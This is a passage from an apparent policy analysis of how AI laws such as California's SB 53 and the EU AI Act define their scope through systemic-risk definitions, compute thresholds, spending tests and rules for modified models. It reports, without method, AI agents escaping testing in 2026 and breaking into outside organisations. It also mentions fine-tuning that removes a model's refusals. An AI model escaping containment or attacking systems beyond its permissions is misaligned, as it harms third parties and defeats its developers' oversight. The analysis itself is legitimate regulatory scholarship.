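One argument for a broader list is that some harms never produce an incident. Suppose a popular model's advice raises each user's yearly risk of death by one in 100,000. With 100 million users, that is 1,000 deaths a year, 20 times SB 53's threshold of 50, but the threshold would not apply because no single event caused them. Violations of rights can build up in the same way, for example through many separate rejections of job applications. Concentration of power may be the hardest harm to leave for later, because the courts, newspapers and rival firms that could correct it might be weaker by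 then.

Lists also go out of date, because people can only list dangers they have thought of. The categories in the AI Act's first draft, for example, became outdated when ChatGPT appeared.

The cost of covering a broad list of harms depends on which firms have to assess them. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk applies only to developers of the most advanced models, who can afford to employ people to assess risks to democracy and fundamental rights. Applying the same definition to every firm that adapts a model would cost far more, and most of those firms would have little to contribute.

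The Code requires developers to consider four specified risks and to look for others. This is a sensible compromise because it guarantees some attention to the worst outcomes without ruling out other risks. Its weakness is that the developer both searches for those other risks and decides whether it has found any.

### Who decides what counts as systemic

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that this problem starts with the AI Act itself. Lawmakers added the term "systemic risk" late in the drafting. It was already common in finance, where it means a chain of failures through connected banks and markets, as in the well-documented crisis of 2008. In the AI Act, it also includes harms that arise from how a model interacts with society. These harms are much harder to identify, and there is little record of them. Carey cites one taxonomy of these risks with thirteen headings and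 fifty contributing factors.

Carey concludes that "systemic risk" is mainly a label for lawmakers' uncertainty about what these models will do. By making it a legal category, the Act "institutionalises" that uncertainty instead of resolving it. A model is either in the category or out of it, without the graded levels that the Act uses for AI systems. The definition doesn't settle which harms matter or how much, so companies are left to make many of those decisions.

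Carey also sees a gap between models and products. The systemic-risk duties apply to the model, but the harm may come from a product built on it. If that product is not in one of the Act's high-risk categories, it may not get close scrutiny. Carey still considers regulation of GPAI models essential.

The point about delegation is weaker for the four risks in the Code, because a company that has signed the Code can't decide to skip them, but it is much stronger for the rest. Delegating also makes practical sense because the developer knows most about its model. But a company has little to gain from finding an unlisted risk, since each one means more work and perhaps a delayed release.

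The EU had already tried this approach in the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms, which requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks at least once a year and then reduce them. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) compares that law with the AI Act. The Digital Services Act lists some systemic risks but does not define the term, so the category is open. The AI Act's definition looks closed, but Palumbo argues that there may be little difference in practice, because harm to "society as a whole" could include almost anything. Both laws also let companies choose which risks to reduce and how, under the Commission's supervision.

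The laws differ more clearly in why they cover a company. One covers platforms because they have a great many users, while the other can cover a GPAI model for its capabilities even if it has few customers. Covering a model for its capabilities makes sense for dangers such as help with making a pathogen, where one user may be enough to cause the harm.

The comparison suggests that a definition does little to narrow a law's scope if it ends in a phrase as broad as "society as a whole". Naming particular harms, as the Code does, gives developers more specific guidance.

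### Regulating uses, or relying on the courts

Some critics think a special law on models is the wrong tool. Without one, lawmakers would not need a list of harms from models. They could instead regulate uses, with one set of rules for hiring software and another for medical devices, whatever model they use. Or they could rely on existing law, such as the rules on negligence, fraud and breach of contract.

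Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* argues for relying on existing law, especially the common law, which judges develop case by case. Dickinson argues that people have greeted new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, first with wonder and then with fear, and that the fear produces hasty laws. Legislators can't gather the detailed and quickly changing information they would need to write good laws, so they fix answers "before the questions have even stabilized". Large companies have the most at stake in the details and tend to shape them. The procedures for changing the rules are so slow that the rules stay in force after the technology has moved on.

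Judges, by contrast, rule on harms that have already happened, with the facts in front of them. The principles they apply are general enough to outlast any particular technology: "Fraud is still fraud." Dickinson accepts that the law must sometimes change, but thinks such changes should be "rare, modest, and general".

Relying on liability would be simple in some respects. Nobody would have to set a compute threshold, define systemic risk, update a list or predict rare disasters from almost no data. Liability would also cover slow and unexpected harms if a victim could prove them in court.

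Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to check users' ages. The small platform Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and another, Mastodon, said it didn't have the means to comply. But this example doesn't transfer well to SB 53, whose main duties don't apply to small companies. Large companies might still influence the rules in their own favour, but they bear the heaviest costs.

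Regulating uses has a different problem, the number of firms involved. Suppose, with made-up figures, that five developers supply models to 20,000 firms. A €1 million safety assessment of each developer's model would cost €5 million in total. A €10,000 check at every firm would cost €200 million, and most firms could not examine the model properly anyway. Firms still need rules for problems that depend on the use, such as an unfair hiring process. Terrorists who want a chatbot's help with a pathogen, however, will ignore rules on its use.

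Under liability law, a court can award damages only after the harm, though the prospect of paying should make companies careful beforehand. This incentive is weaker when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. If a company worth €10 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of causing €100 billion of damage, the expected harm is €100 million. The company can lose at most €10 billion, so its own expected loss is €10 million, and liability alone gives it little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Victims would also have to show that the model contributed to the harm, which could be difficult if an attacker had used several sources.

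Dickinson's argument is therefore more convincing for harms that are common, limited in size and easy to trace, such as fraud. For rare and enormous harms, some duties need to apply before any harm occurs. The two approaches can also work together, because a court deciding whether a developer was careless could compare its conduct with its published safety framework.

### Training, internal use and release

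A law based on uses also doesn't cover a model that has no users yet, but AI agents can do harm during testing, as some did in 2026 when they hacked outside organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Google reported a similar case in September (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

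Release is the easiest stage to regulate, because it has a public date and the developer has a finished model to test. But duties that begin at release would come too late to prevent an accident in the laboratory. Starting them at training would be early enough, and the developer knows by then roughly how much compute it plans to use. However, nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, so there is little to assess.

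Before releasing a model, a company may let its own staff use it for anything from legal work to designing the next model, sometimes for a long time. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A company's internal models are often its most capable and may have access to its code and computers. Outsiders usually don't know when that access began.

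California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to cover the risks from "internal use" in their safety frameworks. The AI Act has no explicit equivalent, and lawyers disagree about whether its wording has the same effect.

### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The disagreement now has practical consequences. The Commission has been looking into the hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office thought the documents both companies had already handed over were insufficient, so it sent formal requests for information. One subject of the requests was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

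On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson as saying, more cautiously, that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

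The companies' best defence is probably Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a GPAI model has a similar exclusion. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing.

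The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after another escape from testing in May, which suggests that the Act applies to at least some tests.

Recital 97 of the Act supports both sides on whether the Act applies to internal use. One sentence says the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The law firm Weil relies on this sentence when it answers the question "Generally, no". But the next sentence says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A recital can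 help a court interpret an article but can't override it.

Pistillo gives a more detailed argument for covering internal use. Before employees can do much with a model, the company normally has to build it into a system with tools and permissions. The Act applies to systems that a company puts into service, including "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, if a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as on the market. The duties for models should therefore apply even if no customer has bought anything. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act could then cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its strongest.

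Pistillo accepts an exception, in Article 2(6), for models and systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. How much of an AI company's research on its own models would qualify is unclear. Pistillo would also leave out testing that takes place before internal use begins. The result may therefore depend on what a model was doing when it escaped:

- **It was already on sale, and the developer was testing it further.** Article 2(8) seems to give the developer little help, because it only excludes activity before a model reaches the market.
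- **It was unreleased, but staff were already using it.** Pistillo's argument applies if the use was in the EU. A company with all its staff and servers in California could dispute that.
- **It was unreleased and in its first tests.** Article 2(8) seems to exclude this, unless the Commission's lifecycle reading prevails. If the developer then abandons the model, it may never reach the market at all.

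OpenAI's case could involve more than one of these. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes the company's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. Existing liability law might not settle the matter more easily. Gori pointed out that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. With an AI agent, a court would have to decide whether losing control excuses the developer or is itself what the developer did wrong.

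Lawmakers could avoid most of this argument by specifying the stage at which duties begin, though they would still have to define where testing ends and internal use begins. One option is to start only a few duties early. The law could require a developer training a very large model to keep it contained and report any escape, even if the developer never released it. The full risk assessment could wait until staff or customers were about to use the model. This would bring regulators into research, which the exemption is meant to prevent, but only into research on a scale that few laboratories can afford.

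### Questions for a scope clause

A useful trial for any scope clause is an awkward case, such as a model that breaks into another company's network during a test and never goes on sale. A drafter should be able to answer these questions about it:

1. Could a developer design a test for the harm from the wording alone? If not, who decides whether it has looked hard enough?
2. Does the harm have to come from a single incident, or do many small ones add up?
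3. How likely does the harm have to be before the developer must act?
4. Does the clause cover harm that a much weaker model could have done just as well?
5. Who can add a new harm to the list, and how long would that take?
6. On what date do the duties begin, and could an outsider find it out?
7. Do the duties still apply if the developer never releases the model?
8. Does another law already cover the harm, and if it works by making the company pay, could the company afford to?

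## Deciding who is covered by training compute

After choosing which harms to address and when duties begin, lawmakers need a trigger that identifies the right models and companies. Most have chosen training compute. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, and the AI Act set one of 10^25 FLOP the following year. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the three American states use its threshold of 10^26.

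### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. The model learns from text that the developer has cut into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For an ordinary training run, engineers use this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies the parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find how the parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts.

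| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The first model would cross the EU's threshold if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. The second is well inside the EU's systemic-risk class but would need almost three times as much compute to reach the American threshold.

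A developer can also estimate training compute from the chips it used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 53,000 chip-weeks. Chips run below full speed in real training, so the developer has to scale down the estimated number of operations. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard method, but think the details matter little when the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold every year. The details could still matter to a company whose model is just under 10^25 operations, for example at 9.8 × 10^24.

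### What goes into the total

The formula fits pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model during post-training. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. Counting compute is more complicated here, because generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, even if the developer discards it, and training on it takes another six.

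Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and its developer trains on half of them. Generating them takes 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the training takes 2.1 × 10^24, which brings the model's total to 9.8 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold. If the developer trains on all the attempts, the total rises to 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

A similar question is whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion of the smaller model's 15 trillion training tokens, generating them takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes "synthetic data generation" in the total, so the smaller model's count rises from 6.3 × 10^24 to just over 10^25. Biden's executive order left synthetic data out. California's SB 53 lists fine-tuning, reinforcement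 learning and other material modifications, but not synthetic data. Two governments could therefore reach different totals for the same model.

Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining. They argued that the research linking compute to performance was about pretraining, and that firms fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be impractical. They also pointed out that fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% at most in the large models they knew of. This last reason is now weaker. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute for reasoning training, a kind of post-training that teaches models to work through problems at length, had been growing about tenfold every three to five months. Pretraining compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. A rule that ignored post-training would be simpler, but it could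 soon miss most of the compute used to train a model.

### How the EU classifies a model

The AI Act uses its 10^25 threshold as the start of a procedure, which Articles 51 and 52 set out:

1. Once a model's training passes 10^25 FLOP, the presumption of high-impact capabilities applies.
2. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it. A company that has planned a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP can't wait until the run is finished.
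3. The developer can argue in its notification that the model's particular characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, and the Commission can reject the argument.
4. The Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size, its training data, its results in capability tests and its number of users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.
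5. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but no sooner than six months after it.

The second and third steps make the EU's threshold more flexible than a simple cut-off. For example, the developer of a hypothetical huge model that only predicts the weather in words could explain why it is harmless. The fourth step addresses models that the threshold wrongly leaves out. In principle, a developer should also notify the Commission about a model below 10^25 FLOP if it has high-impact capabilities.

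In practice, the compute threshold may settle most cases. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that the threshold will probably matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it provides a clear cut-off, while the rest of Article 51 leaves open which models the AI Office should examine. The office can't evaluate every general-purpose model on the market. Caputo thinks the drafters implicitly relied on officials being able to monitor a few leading companies.

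The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which it writes and which the European Parliament or the Council can block. The AI Act requires the Commission to take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The AI Omnibus did not change the threshold, which was still 10^25 in early December 2026.

California chose a slower method. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California State Assembly, the legislature removed that power and instead asked the state's technology department for a yearly report with recommendations on scope. Developers can therefore rely on the 10^26 threshold until the legislature passes another law, but a developer whose dangerous model falls below it can also remain uncovered until then.

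### The case for a crude filter

Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the first full case for compute thresholds. They argued that a regulator needs an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and that compute is the best one available, though they didn't claim that it measures danger.

Part of the argument for using training compute is that it loosely tracks risk. In experiments, a model's errors in predicting text fall fairly steadily as its developer adds compute, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Models that predict text better also tend to be more capable at other tasks. A more capable model could do more harm if misused, and more people will probably rely on it.

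Training compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test and no users to count. The calculation costs almost nothing and doesn't reveal how the model works, and the company that rents out the chips could check the result. Using less compute to stay under the threshold normally makes the model worse, so developers have less reason to do it. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also exempts small companies without anyone having to define "small".

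Transformer's late-2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends using compute to decide which models need testing. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had just questioned whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and compute at all, rather than on its actual risks. The article replies that measuring every model's actual risks would mean running expensive tests on thousands of models that obviously don't have dangerous capabilities. Large companies could afford those tests, but start-ups couldn't. With a compute filter, only a handful of developers have to run the tests, and any restrictions then depend on the results.

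Heim and Koessler also thought regulators should decide little from the compute threshold alone. A company whose model crosses it could be required to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, but what it must then do about those risks should depend mostly on the test results. They accepted some precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. The EU's systemic-risk duties roughly follow this design.

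Both arguments depend on dangerous abilities appearing first in the models with the most compute. That assumption was reasonable in 2024. Transformer observed that the leading models came in waves, each made up of models with similar compute and abilities, so a threshold set between one wave and the next would cover the new models before anyone knew what they could do.

### What the count misses

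In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that compute was a poor proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that this misunderstood the purpose of the thresholds, which serve as a filter and don't have to measure risk precisely. But they still have to catch the right models, and later developments have made that harder.

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, sets out three problems. One is that some compute improves a model much more than other compute. OpenAI's o1-high was probably a version of GPT-4o with extra reasoning training and more computing time for each answer. It scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, against 50%. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training used less than a tenth as much compute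 as GPT-4o's pretraining. If so, a regulator who looked only at total training compute would have seen little difference between the two models.

Another problem is that some of the compute that improves a model is used outside its own training run. The clearest case is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Most counting rules include the student's training compute but not the teacher's. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 4 × 10^26 FLOP and a student with 8 × 10^24. The student could be nearly as useful to an attacker as the teacher, but its own training compute would be below both the EU and state thresholds. Developers also build reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. These can take a lot of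 compute, and their quality strongly affects what the main model learns.

Counting all of this compute might not solve the problem. If a student model's total includes all of its teacher's compute, a tiny model that a very large one taught only to summarise emails would be assigned at least as much compute as the large one. And nobody knows how the different kinds of compute should be weighted.

The third problem is that training compute doesn't reflect improvements made after training. A model can do more with a web browser, a programming environment and well-designed instructions, and Epoch AI gives Anthropic's Claude Code as an example. Many models also do better if they use more compute on each answer. A customer who lets a model work on a problem for ten hours may get much more out of it than one who stops it after ten seconds, yet the training total is the same for both. The developer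 can't include customers' future compute use in a calculation it makes before training. It could test the model with good tools and plenty of time to work, but the regulator would then be relying on a test instead of the compute count.

Caputo also worried that if pretraining stopped producing large gains, because developers were running out of good text or money, many more companies might catch up by other methods. Officials could then no longer watch just a short list of firms with enormous computing clusters. Caputo suggested monitoring other inputs as well, such as data and the compute that models use when they answer. That would give regulators a better view, but they would have to measure several things instead of the one used for the threshold.

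None of these critics shows that compute is useless. Epoch AI thinks the most advanced capabilities will probably keep appearing where companies use the most compute, and that compute can still help identify which models deserve scrutiny. But it doubts that moving the threshold every few years will be enough. Officials could lower the threshold if better pretraining were the only change, but several new techniques are interacting, so they don't know how far to lower it.

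### Too many models above, some strong ones below

Forecasts suggest that a fixed threshold will cover more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many released models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
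| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They started from the world's total computing power for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is a weighted average of two other estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and they say the weighting is subjective. They assumed that 40% of the total would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divided this training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern in 296 models from 2017 to 2023.

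Training compute is heavily concentrated in the largest models. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 90% of the training compute in the data, or about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the average model in that group used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the group would contain six models. When total compute grows and the split stays the same, there is room for more large models.

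The forecast depends heavily on how much of each year's compute goes into the single largest run. At most two companies can train a model that large if it takes half of the total, but twenty can if it takes a twentieth. Kumar and Manning's data also leave out many less prominent models, so the medians are likely to be too low. Other factors reduce the number of models that EU law will cover. Some will never be on sale in Europe, and the Act might not treat image and video generators as general-purpose models. The forecast also counts models rather than companies, and a developer with eight models can reuse much of its paperwork across them.

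Even so, an office that could become familiar with 30 models in 2025 may have to deal with 165 models three and a half years later, which seems to be a reason to raise the threshold.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave a reason to lower the compute threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, backslashN pointed to a clarification from Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic didn't get below 10^26 by leaving out post-training.

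"Most" allows for exceptions. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement, and guessed that they had. If so, the strongest models may still be those trained with the most compute, as Transformer's argument requires. But a 10^26 threshold would still miss models that are slightly behind them and ahead of nearly everything from a year earlier.

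The disclosure also weakens one of Heim and Koessler's practical points. Outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models used, so their estimates were a poor check on the company's own count. A cloud provider or an inspector with access to records could check the count more accurately, but most large developers keep their compute figures secret from competitors.

Algorithms improve so quickly that any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) compares models across many tests and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match this year's 10^26 FLOP model with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP next year, and with less than 10^25 after about 15 months. The estimate is an average over many models, and the compute needed for a particular capability could fall faster or more slowly.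 Even so, if a threshold were left unchanged for five years, a model trained with that much compute would be far more capable at the end than at the start.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible because companies are building more large models while also getting more out of smaller ones. A fixed threshold can therefore become more over-inclusive and more under-inclusive at the same time, and moving it in either direction makes one of these errors worse. Heim and Koessler anticipated this, giving reasons to lower thresholds as algorithms improve and to raise them as less wealthy companies exceed them or as experience shows that the models above them are safe.

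Kumar and Manning examined an alternative, a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Their median forecast is that a law covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep a regulator's workload predictable. But developers would have to know the size of their rivals' largest run. And if a competitor trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the law would no longer cover the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model, even though that model would be no safer than before. A moving threshold would also not help regulators catch highly efficient models.

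### What SB 53 asks of a model below 10^26

Kaplan's disclosure has different consequences for different duties in SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer after one training run above 10^26 FLOP and keeps that status even if it later trains a smaller model. Protection for employees who report dangers depends mainly on that status.

Most of the other duties follow the model. Take an invented company with enough revenue that trained an older model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a newer, better one from scratch with 6 × 10^25:

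| Question | Older model, 2 × 10^26 | Newer model, 6 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the safety framework cover it? | Yes | No |
| Does its release require a transparency report? | Yes | No |
| Must the company report serious safety incidents involving it? | Yes | No |
| Must the company send the state summaries of the risks from using it internally? | Yes | No |
| Is it presumed to be in the EU's systemic-risk class? | Yes | Yes |

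The company can voluntarily apply its framework to the newer model, and most companies would probably find it odd not to. But the law's strictest requirements apply to the older, weaker model. If the company had never trained that model, it wouldn't be a frontier developer, however capable the newer one was.

Whether a newer model is covered can depend on whether it is a modified version of an older one. A fine-tuned copy of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 floating-point operations keeps the original's total and stays above the threshold. If the developer instead trains a student model from scratch by distillation, it is not obvious that any of the original's compute counts toward the student's total. Two models with the same abilities could therefore be treated differently because of how their developer made them.

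Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports McCandlish as saying that the company had always called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do. Since the lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models, the request is fairly good evidence that the company believes the current one misses something. At 10^25, the invented company's newer model would come under every duty in the table.

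McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 alone had kept the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, but compute may not be the whole explanation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's view that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Under the law, loss of control over a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a website break-in normally doesn't. Lowering the compute threshold would bring more models under the law, but California would also have to change its definition of a critical safety incident to require developers to report similar break-ins.

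California is considering bigger changes. In November 2026, the Governor announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during and after training (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature applied the standards to every AI company, the compute threshold would matter much less, and the small companies it now exempts would have new duties.

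### When a modified model becomes a new one

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a separate compute threshold for modified models. A firm that modifies another developer's general-purpose model becomes the legal developer of the result if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

For the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the amount that puts a new model in the systemic-risk class. Fine-tuning usually takes 1% of pretraining compute, which for this model is 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, far below the limit.

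This rule is clear enough for a firm of thirty people to apply without a lawyer. Suppose the firm fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of its own documents. The formula gives 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, and the limit is a third of 6.3 × 10^24, or 2.1 × 10^24. The firm is below the limit by a factor of 50,000.

If the original developer keeps its compute secret, the guidelines let the firm use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. This is workable, but oddly, a company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the larger model would be well below the limit if it knew the original figure and above it if it didn't.

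The more serious weakness, which affects all compute thresholds, is that a small modification can change a model a great deal. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model, which raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, according to Epoch AI. The extra training used about a fifth as much compute as the original pretraining. If an outside firm knew the original figure and did the same to the 3.6 × 10^25 model, it would use 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP and would not become the legal developer. A firm that used a few hours of fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals to discuss pathogens would not either. In the second case, the original developer would have tested only the version that refuses, and the firm that removed the refusals would have no systemic-risk duties.

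Researchers in Oxford have proposed a hybrid test that would keep the compute limit and add a check on whether the modification creates new risks or increases existing ones. A firm that removed safeguards could then become responsible for the result even if it used hardly any compute. This would close the worst gap, but it would bring back the uncertainty that the one-third guideline removes. A firm that fine-tunes a model on medical records, for example, would have to ask whether it has increased any of the risks, and most such firms don't have the expertise to answer.

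The Commission could limit that burden by naming the changes that require a check, such as removing safety training or adding training on dangerous biology, and applying only the compute limit to everyone else. The thirty-person firm would then have to make one calculation and read a short list. Someone would still have to keep the list up to date, and a firm could find a dangerous change that wasn't on it.

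## Deciding who is covered by company size, capability or several tests

Efficient developers can now build leading models below a compute threshold, and a less advanced firm can exceed it with a mediocre model. Lawmakers could instead base coverage on the company, regardless of which models it trains, or on what its models can do. They could also combine several criteria, as California does with compute and revenue.

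### A billion dollars of research

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for entity-based regulation, in which a statute covers large AI developers as organisations rather than particular models or uses. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work on advanced models, trained on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks at about the level of a typical human or above. They offer this wording only as an illustration, and lawmakers could, for example, choose a different amount or count only spending on compute.

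The main advantage of a spending test is that nobody has to count the compute used for each model. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and a compute rule has to specify whether the lost work counts. A model that keeps learning after release never has a final compute total. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a covered model that helps to discover a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. A compute rule would have to specify whether the earlier model's contribution makes the new one covered, and whether that changes if human researchers did much of the work. A law could settle all of these questions, but states with nearly identical thresholds might settle them differently. A spending test includes the cost of crashed runs and failed experiments in the company's annual total.

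The law also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and give them new tools, so a rule that requires a report on each new model has to specify which changes make a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and separately on any big decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially. Officials would still have to decide what is "major", but that question is more relevant to the danger than whether two sets of parameters are the same model.

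According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single training run. That developer would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A compute threshold for each run would miss it, but a test of annual spending would probably catch it.

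Spending can also be counted in different ways. Suppose a company buys $3 billion of chips and uses them 40% for research and 60% for serving customers. It could report the whole purchase, the research share of $1.2 billion, or that share spread over four years, which is $300 million a year. Only the third figure is below the limit. Accountants routinely handle such questions, and the method would hardly matter for the largest developers, but a company near the limit would need a clear rule.

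### Risks inside the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI development is closer to banking than to drug making. A drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so American law mostly regulates drugs product by product. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so banking law focuses more on the institution.

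Some of the dangers they describe have little to do with any model's properties. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Other dangers come from combining models. One model might be a very capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology, while a much weaker model has that knowledge. A rule that assessed each model alone could miss what someone might do with both. It could also miss a group of small models working in parallel, each trained with too little compute to be covered. The escapes from testing in 2026 fit this argument, since containment depends on how a company runs its tests as well as on the model.

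A law could use a test based on models to decide which companies it covers, but impose duties on the whole company. For example, it could cover any company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, and regulate that company's security, staff and internal use of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a possible intermediate step, though it would bring back the problems of counting compute.

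### Small, split and harmless companies

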